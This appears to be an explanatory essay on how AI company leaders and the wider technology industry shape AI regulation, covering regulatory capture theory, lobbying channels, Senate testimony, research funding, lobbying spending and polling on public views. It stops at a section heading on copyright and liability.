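# The Influence of Technology Industry Leaders on AI Regulation

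## What does it mean for an industry to shape the law that governs it?

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, technical standards and enforcement decisions that set duties for companies that build or use AI systems. The European Union adopted the first broad law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024, and several American states have passed narrower ones. The companies that must obey these laws also took part in making them by meeting legislators, paying lobbyists, answering consultations and proposing wording. Influence here means any effect a company has on the content, timing or enforcement of a law, whether the public gains or loses.

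The industry leaders are the founders, chief executives and main investors of companies that build or finance advanced AI, along with the companies acting on their behalf. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook, now Meta. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are known as frontier developers, and laws usually identify them by computing power or revenue. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also counts businesses that deploy AI systems, trade associations, cloud companies and hardware suppliers as part of the industry. These groups don't always want the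 same law, because a duty that legislators remove from a model's developer may fall to the business that uses the model.

### The stages of lawmaking

A company can affect a rule long before anyone votes on it, and long after. Officials first decide which problems deserve a law. A legislature that has spent a year on faked videos will probably write a different statute from one that has spent it on biological weapons. Someone then writes a first draft. In the European Union, this is nearly always the European Commission, the Union's executive. In Congress and the American state legislatures, any member can introduce a bill, and staff, an advocacy group or a company may write the text. The draft sets the definitions from which later arguments start.

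American legislators then amend a bill in committee and on the floor. In Europe, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position and then settle the final text with the Commission in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. The European Union has no executive veto, but an American bill next goes to the president or a governor, who can veto it. A company that has lost in the legislature can therefore still try to persuade that one person.

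A signed law still leaves much undecided. A statute may require "adequate" testing of a model but let a standards body decide which tests are adequate. An enforcement agency then decides whom to investigate and how many staff to assign. Lax enforcement can make a strict law largely ineffective, which is why Wei and colleagues look for harmful outcomes in how policies are enforced and how the responsible institutions are designed, as well as in how policies are worded. Influence is hardest to trace at the earliest stages of lawmaking, because a bill that nobody introduced leaves no drafts to compare.

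### Stigler and the rules that keep rivals out

The suspicion that companies come to control their own regulators is at least as old as federal regulation in the United States. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only, and that it would favor the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled the Commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter proves only that an interested observer made a prediction.

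In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for that industry's benefit. The state can coerce, which no company can do, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price-fixing.

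Stigler explained that industries often forgo cash subsidies because the money attracts new firms. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about 5 billion dollars a year, when 2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the refiners just as well, except that they would have had to share it with new refiners. He therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously and truckers seeking to enter were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

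By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and railroads had reason to want low limits, because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler also compared the limits statistically across the 48 states. He found that states allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farms had many trucks, where the average railroad haul was long (so trucks competed less with railroads) and where the roads were good. These factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states.

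George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" became the founding text of capture theory, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler also claimed too much. He admitted exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but treated them as rare.

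### Why five firms can outweigh 300 million people

A theory that industries shape the laws governing them has to explain why voters put up with it. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler's explanation drew on the economist Mancur Olson's earlier work on the problem of collective action, which held that people who share an interest often fail to act on it together, and that large groups fail more often than small ones.

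A hypothetical safety rule would cost five AI firms $200 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The firms would lose $1 billion in total and the public would gain $3 billion, so the country would be $2 billion better off overall.

If the rule would cost one of the firms 200 million dollars, a 5 million dollar campaign against it pays for itself by cutting the rule's chance of passing by 2.5 percentage points. The firm could sensibly fund that campaign alone. If it would rather share the cost, it needs to coordinate with only four other firms, and all of them will notice if one doesn't pay.

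Each citizen has 10 dollars at stake, and most people value the hour it would take to read the bill at more than that. If a letter to a legislator had a one in a million chance of deciding the matter, it would be worth a thousandth of a cent to its writer. Citizens could pool their money, and one dollar from each would make a fund of 300 million dollars and leave everybody 9 dollars ahead if the rule passed. But people who gave nothing would also get the 10 dollars, so each person does slightly better by keeping the dollar and hoping that others pay, which economists call free riding. When most people reason this way, the fund never forms, and the rule may fail even though its benefits are three times its costs.

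A policy often matters little to each member of the public but a great deal to the industry it affects. The Texas Politics Project uses the example of electricity prices, where a household may pay a few dollars more a month while a utility has millions at stake. Politicians respond to this imbalance. Stigler argued that a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten industries working to elect someone more obliging, and cannot stay in office on the votes of people who would have mildly disliked each favour.

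The example leaves out other groups that organise. Greenpeace and the Sierra Club have had a large part in American environmental rules, which ProMarket concedes Stigler's framework does not easily explain. Customers can also organise when they are few and have much to lose. Livestock farmers are customers of veterinarians, and Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Stigler also allowed that the effect weakens when information becomes easier for voters to get, and a scandal or serious accident makes it easier. The arithmetic therefore gives a reason to expect firms to have an advantage when few people are watching, but it doesn't settle who wins on an issue that voters already care about.

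### From too much regulation to too little

The firms in the example want to stop a rule, whereas Stigler was mostly interested in firms that wanted one. Later writers broadened the concept of capture to cover both. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, describes a broad sense of the term that covers special interests' influence on any form of state intervention. In this sense, a tax break or a weakened bill can qualify, as can a licence that shuts out competitors. The review also goes beyond Stigler's account of how influence works, covering models in which officials expect industry jobs, lobbyists provide information selectively, or special interests put outright pressure on officials.

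Carpenter and Moss call the opposite of Stigler's case corrosive capture. It occurs when organised firms make regulation less strict than the legislature intended, or than would serve the public interest. One of their examples is American mortgage lending. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind federally chartered lenders. This preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, removed rules without any legislature voting to repeal them.

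In the book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now the more common kind. Many modern rules on health, safety and the environment apply across industries, and firms in every industry can agree that they want lower costs, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner instead concluded from the same change that the word "capture" was no longer useful, since firms now mostly fight regulation rather than try to seize it. Academics have largely adopted the broader usage. In debates about AI, however, Wei and colleagues find that most commentators still mean Stigler's version, in which established companies back strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. People who disagree about whether AI companies have "captured" their regulators may therefore be talking about opposite outcomes.

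### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

Suppose a bill orders developers to run a test that nobody knows how to perform. Company engineers explain the difficulty, and the committee substitutes a test that works and catches the same dangers. The companies have changed the law, perhaps decisively, and the public is better off. If this counted as capture, so would every useful conversation between a legislator and a company engineer, in a field where companies employ many of the experts. Suppose instead that legislators, in a hurry and without talking to any company, write a definition so loose that it misses the most dangerous systems. The public is worse off, but the legislators are at fault. More time or better staff might have prevented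 the mistake, but limits on lobbying would not have. The two-part test separates problems that need different remedies.

Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard, requiring that the industry acted with the intent to move policy away from the public interest and that policy moved that way repeatedly or consistently. A company that sincerely believes its proposal is good for everyone could fail that test and still meet Wei and colleagues' definition.

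Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's net benefit but the public is still better off than with no rule. They call it strong when the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement.

In the invented example, *B* − *K* is 2 billion dollars. If the firms win a loophole that cuts the benefit to 5 dollars a person and their own costs to 160 million dollars each, the rule brings 1.5 billion dollars in benefits for 0.8 billion in costs. This is weak capture, which has destroyed 1.3 billion dollars of value but left a rule worth keeping. If the loophole had cut the benefit to 2 dollars a person, the rule would bring only 0.6 billion dollars in benefits at the same cost, and repeal would be an improvement. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst, which makes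 repair better than repeal in most cases.

Rules that do good on balance can still favour some firms over others. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's restatement of Stigler. Peltzman gives the example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but drove many small banks out of the market through compliance costs. Large banks gained from this, but their gain alone does not show that they arranged it.

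### The problem of proof

To show that a company changed a law, one has to know what the law would have been without the company, which nobody can observe. Researchers have often instead inferred who was responsible for a law from who benefited, roughly as Stigler recommended. But every regulation moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so a search for winners always finds some. In the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter adds that a rule may match an industry's wishes only because the industry and the public wanted the same thing. Stigler's trucking example is open to that objection. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, but a legislature that cared only about its roads would have done the same.

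An industry's support for a law does not prove that the industry shaped it. In 1901 Minnesota required a licence for anyone operating an elevator in a city of more than 50,000 people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article critical of statutes written for single technologies, remarks that the law must have pleased the elevator operators' union, and cites a newspaper report in which the union plans to shut out operators without licences. That motive fits Stigler's theory, but the report dates from May 1902, a year after the law passed. The union may have lobbied for the law earlier, or it may only have welcomed the law once it existed.

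In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters. Later scholars took this as a classic case of incumbents keeping out competition, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and, as Moss and Carpenter report, found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision as the broadcasters. Similarly, when a subject is complex, a regulator who honestly pursues the public interest may still make decisions that look friendly to business, because business holds the information.

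Documents and the order of events can give much stronger evidence of influence than any correlation, as when a company sends a legislator new wording and it appears in the next draft. Even then, the legislator may have had the same advice from a university or been persuaded on the merits. Counts of lobbying are weaker evidence of influence. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits for patterns of what it calls corporate capture. The lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports 249 cases that fit. The count is useful evidence of how much companies try to influence regulation, but it doesn't show how any particular law would have read without their efforts.

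The other half of the definition is also difficult, because it requires a standard of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss mention two candidates, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. They ask only that anyone who alleges capture state a standard clearly enough for others to show it wrong. There is little agreement on what that standard should be for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals, including innovation, privacy and the prevention of harm. An exemption for small developers might be judged a success at promoting innovation but a failure at preventing harm.

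One partial test of whether an industry has captured an agency is whether the agency has departed from the statute it applies. This test works poorly for the first laws on a new technology, because the legislature is still deciding what the rules should be and there is no earlier instruction to measure it against. An accusation of capture then depends on the accuser's own view of what a good law would have contained.

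## How do AI companies reach the people who write the law?

A company can approach lawmakers directly, through lobbyists and executives, or try to influence the experts and journalists lawmakers rely on. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn which channels matter in American AI policy. They showed each expert a table of channels and asked which companies were using most. Agenda-setting, the effort to decide which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Nine interviews dealt with companies' control of information, seven with policymakers' deference to industry figures, and seven with the media.

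These counts show which channels the experts had noticed, so a less visible channel would get a low count. Only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in Congress. The rest were with academics and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews are also nearly three years old. Only four experts then considered donations important, but AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

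Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. But many were uneasy about how much influence it had, and most feared this would lead to weak rules or none.

### Lobbyists, dinners and trade associations

A lobbyist typically asks to meet a legislator or the aide who handles the subject, then explains how a bill would affect the client and suggests a change. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and to report each quarter their spending and the subjects they lobbied on. The reports list the chambers and agencies a lobbyist contacted, but not the individual officials or what the lobbyist told them.

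AI companies usually have little trouble getting meetings with elected officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Other experts described private meetings and salon dinners, and one had attended dinners that went right up to the limits on gifts. Privacy also lets a company take a different position from its public one. Wei and colleagues note, citing press reports, that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

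Companies also have far more lobbyists than their critics do. In 2023, industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites an analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that by 2025 more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, most of them for corporate interests. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five of the 535 members of Congress. Of these, 111 worked for Google's parent, Alphabet, and 86 for Meta.

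Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two other experts believed that the largest members have the most say in an association's decisions. A legislator who hears from an association may therefore mistake the view of a few big firms for an industry consensus. Another expert considered apparent consensus the most powerful channel of influence because governments so often defer to it.

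### Supplying the words

An aide who covers technology along with several other subjects may have a week to define an "advanced AI model". A lobbyist can save the aide work by supplying a definition, which may well be better than the one the aide would have written but may also exclude the client's main product. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists drafting legislative proposals among the usual uses of corporate lobbying money, often through industry groups.

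Draft wording is most valuable before an official text exists. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal is drawn up may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like.

Companies can also try to add a clause late in the process. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes to get a new clause into the Kids Online Safety Act during Senate negotiations. The clause would have given the industry complete immunity from legal claims about child safety and privacy. This account comes from an opponent, and a dated copy of the clause with Meta's name on it would be stronger evidence.

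### Officials who change employer

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. A former official who joins a company brings contacts and a sense of what a committee will accept. Officials still in office may also avoid antagonising companies that could later hire them.

A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Schumer later held the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings at which senators heard from company leaders and others. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. An expert mentioned the case to Wei and colleagues as an example of the revolving door, but it is weak evidence because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and almost any organizer would have invited it.

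The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a serious problem in AI policy. One expected it to become serious after laws took effect, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written the first rules. Another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside the industry.

Companies also help pay for technical advisers inside government. A former congressional staffer thought that offices with these advisers were sometimes less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. This may reflect the sponsors' influence, or the advisers may know which proposals would fail.

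Some executives advise the government without leaving their companies. Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, all sit on the White House's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, according to Issue One.

### Deciding what the problem is

Information capture is influence gained by controlling what policymakers know, hear first or have time to read. Agenda-setting is the form that worried the experts most. If legislators come to see AI mainly as a race against China, a bill that slows American companies starts at a disadvantage, whatever else it does. Wei and colleagues heard that companies regularly made this argument and presented policy as a choice between safety and innovation.

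Agenda-setting can also draw attention away from a subject. One researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images leaves out how police and armies use AI. When critics raise those uses, the researcher said, developers reply that these have nothing to do with them, and policymakers then look elsewhere for someone to regulate.

A company can also set the agenda by acting first. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own handling of dangerous capabilities, and several developers made public, voluntary commitments at the White House that carried no legal penalty of their own. Legislators considering what to put in an AI safety law can copy from these documents, and some experts feared that they would set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A practice that at least one company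 has shown to be workable can be a reasonable starting point for a law.

The former staffer said companies like to argue about engineering details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can always produce more. A critic who argues on the military's terms has mostly lost already. Groups with a stake in the outcome but no engineers, such as tenants' associations or unions, may drop out of the discussion.

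AI companies keep some facts to themselves. OpenAI published much less about GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, than it had about earlier models, and developers say little about their training data. One expert added that companies choose flattering examples of responsible use to suggest that there is less need for a law. The opposite tactic is to send officials more material than they can read. Only one expert raised this, citing the many industry comments on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. However, an agency also receives many comments when a consultation goes well.

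### Testimony in the Senate

Congressional committees invite outsiders to testify and answer questions in public. A hearing gives a company's chief executive several hours with the people who may write the law, with the press watching. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by profession, then went through 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages, most about three lines long, by theme.

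Leach's list of 21 witnesses is more mixed than the paper's description of them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Eight worked for technology companies, among them Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Leach assigns three more to both industry and academia or ethics research, and two had left the industry. The other eight included academics, a state official and three representatives of news publishers and broadcasters, whose interests often conflict with those of AI developers. The list does support a complaint about who was missing, since nobody spoke for a labour union or an environmental group.

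Three beliefs recurred in the testimony and the senators' remarks: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach argues that these beliefs made some kinds of law seem reasonable and others foolish. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Altman wanted any new law to spare smaller companies and open-source models. The head of a firm that detects faked media warned against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Witnesses and senators hardly considered slowing development down. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he did not think it would happen.

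Senators and executives shared these beliefs, but it is less clear who got them from whom. Leach quotes both Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker describing AI as a genie out of the bottle. Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia scientist at the third. The largest claim about benefits, at least 14 quadrillion dollars, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor. Russell and another witness, Yoshua Bengio, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so the subcommittee did invite people who wanted development to slow down.

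Stricter regulation also remained a respectable option after the hearings. Altman himself proposed licences for the most powerful models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included a licensing regime. Leach presents representative quotations but does not count how often industry witnesses and other witnesses expressed each belief, the comparison that would best test the argument.

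### The authority of the people who build it

Executives have a status at such hearings that other witnesses lack. Seven of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were concerned about status, which in this field comes from technical expertise and glamour. Some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside specialists as old and out of date, and say that anyone who really builds these systems knows there is nothing to fear. By that standard, only people in the industry count as experts, yet many people who build the technology are frightened of it. Glamour also gives executives influence, and one expert thought that elected officials echo their opinions because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO".

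This kind of deference is hard to regulate because it requires no payment and often no request. It is also partly deserved. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave the committee useful information that nobody else had, mixed with claims that suited their employer, and the committee had to separate the two.

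### Paying for research and reaching the press

Legislators who distrust lobbyists may turn to a university or a think tank, but AI companies fund many of those too. They pay for laboratories, professorships and doctoral programmes, and they lend the computing power that academics need to study the largest models. Research then tends to drift towards questions that interest the companies.

Companies' money can influence policy without changing anybody's mind. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can find academics who already agree with them and give them advisory posts or time off from teaching. Even if these academics are sincere, policymakers hear more from one side than they otherwise would. Several experts thought that think tanks worked in much the same way.

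Industry money also reaches the industry's critics. At a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, one researcher asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. According to the AI Accountability Lab, large technology companies sponsor that conference and another on AI and ethics. The Lab published its own critique of the industry at the first, and Wei and colleagues published their interviews at the second. Sponsorship evidently does not keep critical papers out, though it could still affect which subjects researchers choose to study.

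Companies reach the press through interviews, sponsored articles and events co-hosted with news outlets. They also buy advertising, and one trade association, TechNet, spent 25 million dollars on a campaign about the benefits of AI. The Lab cites an analysis of *New York Times* reporting on AI in which 67 percent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. The articles tended to call the company sources experts and the civil society sources sceptics. However, a count of quotations does not show whether the coverage was friendly, and both congressional interviewees told Wei and colleagues that news outlets can be strongly hostile to technology companies.

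### Counting cases in the news

The AI Accountability Lab gives the most detailed list of channels, with 27 mechanisms in five categories. Direct influence on policy includes lobbying, private meetings and political contributions. Conflicting involvement covers the revolving door between government and industry, and officials who own shares in the companies they regulate. Market influence includes recruiting small businesses to oppose a bill. The other two categories are shaping knowledge and public debate, and what the Lab calls "elusion of law", which ranges from convenient misreadings of a statute to bribery.

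The Lab tested the list on two sets of news articles. For the first, researchers collected 100 articles on regulation and capture that they had come across, and drew 25 at random. For the second, more systematic set, they searched Google News for articles on AI policy from the months around the summits and the AI Act negotiations, and got 24,629 results. They kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier study had rated highest for reliability, filtered them by words in the title, and judged by hand which titles were relevant. That left 181 articles, from which they sampled 75.

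Two members of the team read each article separately and marked every mechanism they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. The pairs then discussed their differences and dropped any case they could not agree on. The remaining 249 cases therefore reflect the joint judgement of a team that already regarded capture as an emergency. Another team using the same definitions might have reached a quite different number.

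The choice of articles affected the results as much as how they were read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves and in 3 percent of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent, respectively. These figures cannot support a sensible estimate of how common lobbying is. Many of the cases also have little to do with lawmaking. Disregard for existing laws was among the most frequent mechanisms, and a company can breach copyright without influencing any legislators.

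The Lab says it does not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its more useful results are the list of mechanisms, which gives later researchers something definite to look for, and the findings on the arguments for weaker rules. Forty-nine of the articles contained such an argument, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). Governments often repeated the industry's arguments, especially about competitiveness.

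### What lobbying costs and what it buys

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown especially fast, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

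The older technology companies still spend far more.

| Federal lobbying, millions of dollars | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.10 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 |
| Total | 66.64 | 16.61 |

The annual figures are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. The quarterly figures are from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for Amazon's, which Quartz (2026) reported. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again led in the third quarter, spending $5.9 million. Counts of the same filings do not always match. Issue One puts Alphabet's second-quarter spending at $5.3 million, and its figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are well below POGO's, so totals from different groups should not be added.

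These sums cover everything the companies lobby about, including child safety, privacy and energy. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost 130 million dollars from all clients for AI alone in 2025, a record. Some of that money came from groups that oppose the AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than a million dollars in 2025, and that an association of composers and music publishers paid them more than Anthropic did.

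Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from Nvidia's case about whether lobbying money works. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) remarked in July that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* instead treats the year's friendlier policies, including the end of a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, as a reward for big spenders. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, but only to 4.9 million dollars, less than a fifth of Meta's.

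For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied whether the side with more resources wins. They randomly chose 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. They grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into sides, then compared each side's resources with what happened. On most issues nothing changed, and the richer side did not reliably win. Resources were only weakly linked to outcomes, partly because issues worth a lot of money usually attract money on both sides, and partly because rich and poor groups often ended up as allies.

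The book also offers a less comforting explanation. Existing law already reflects the victories of groups that were strong in the past, so those groups mostly need to prevent change. Their spending can then look ineffective even when they are getting what they want. Congress had passed no broad AI law when the companies began to lobby in earnest, so a company content with that only had to prevent one. The book's sample also left out issues that never attracted lobbyists, and so missed much of the effect of agenda-setting.

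Later research complicates this result but doesn't overturn it. Amy McKay's *Buying Policy?* (2012) also found almost no direct relation between an organisation's money and its success, but richer organisations tended to use certain tactics and kinds of lobbyist, some of which were associated with success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes with the preferences of different groups, and concluded that organised business interests had substantial independent influence and average citizens little or none. The study measured which side business groups took, but not how much they spent.

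Heavy spending on lobbying can make sense even if its effects are weak. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying barely changed the chance that a given energy policy became law, yet returned on average more than 130 percent of its cost. The policies were worth so much to the companies that a tiny shift in that chance paid for the lobbying. Similarly, the AI firm in the earlier example needed to shift the chance by only 2.5 percentage points to recover its spending. A shift of that size would be almost impossible to detect in a sample of 98 issues.

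## Do industry leaders want different rules from the public?

Even a very effective lobbying campaign does the public little harm if the company wants the same law as most voters. Two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the second half of 2024 provide a rough test of whether industry leaders and the public agree. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Some of the experts work at companies and others at universities, so they are only an approximate stand-in for industry leaders.

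Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but the two groups hold similar views on regulation. Fifty-six percent of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. About three-quarters of experts think AI will benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Yet about six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than that it will go too far. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be "very positive," 43 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it, according to a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

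### The pace of development and safety testing

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew asked 5,119 adults a similar question that February, and 63 percent said "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly" (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew recorded 16 percent as unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll rated the pace. Some of the 27 percent who told AP-NORC that it was about right may have had no opinion.

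About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could endorse all of them without choosing between them. When a Fox News poll from December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development.

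Industry leaders are split over whether to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports the objections. Zuckerberg wrote that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Huang said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

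Supporters of new law also disagree about how strong it should be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic asks for a government power to block or deter dangerous models, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. Its rules would cover models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, would require developers to submit models to a federal testing centre before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the centre could not stop a release and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether the centre had enough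 staff to test models on time.

Andreessen Horowitz opposes any rules on model development. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argues that governments should instead punish people who use AI to do harm, mostly under existing laws.

| Company | New safety rules | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government may block dangerous models | Coordinated slowdown |
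| OpenAI | Mandatory federal testing, no power to block | Slower than it could be |
| Google | Standards body, probably with industry funding | Agrees with the direction of Amodei's plan |
| Microsoft | Outside evaluators inside companies | Deliberate pacing, with many countries and fields involved |
| Meta | Each company ensures its own safety | Against a coordinated slowdown |
| Nvidia | No new laws | Each company decides for itself |
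| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules on harmful uses only | Warns that slower innovation helps rivals abroad |

Anthropic's position is closest to what the public appears to want, at least in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Respondents were not asked to consider any drawbacks or the chance of a mistaken ban, which probably raised the figure. Even so, the result does not seem to support the position of Meta or Nvidia.

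### Copyright and liability

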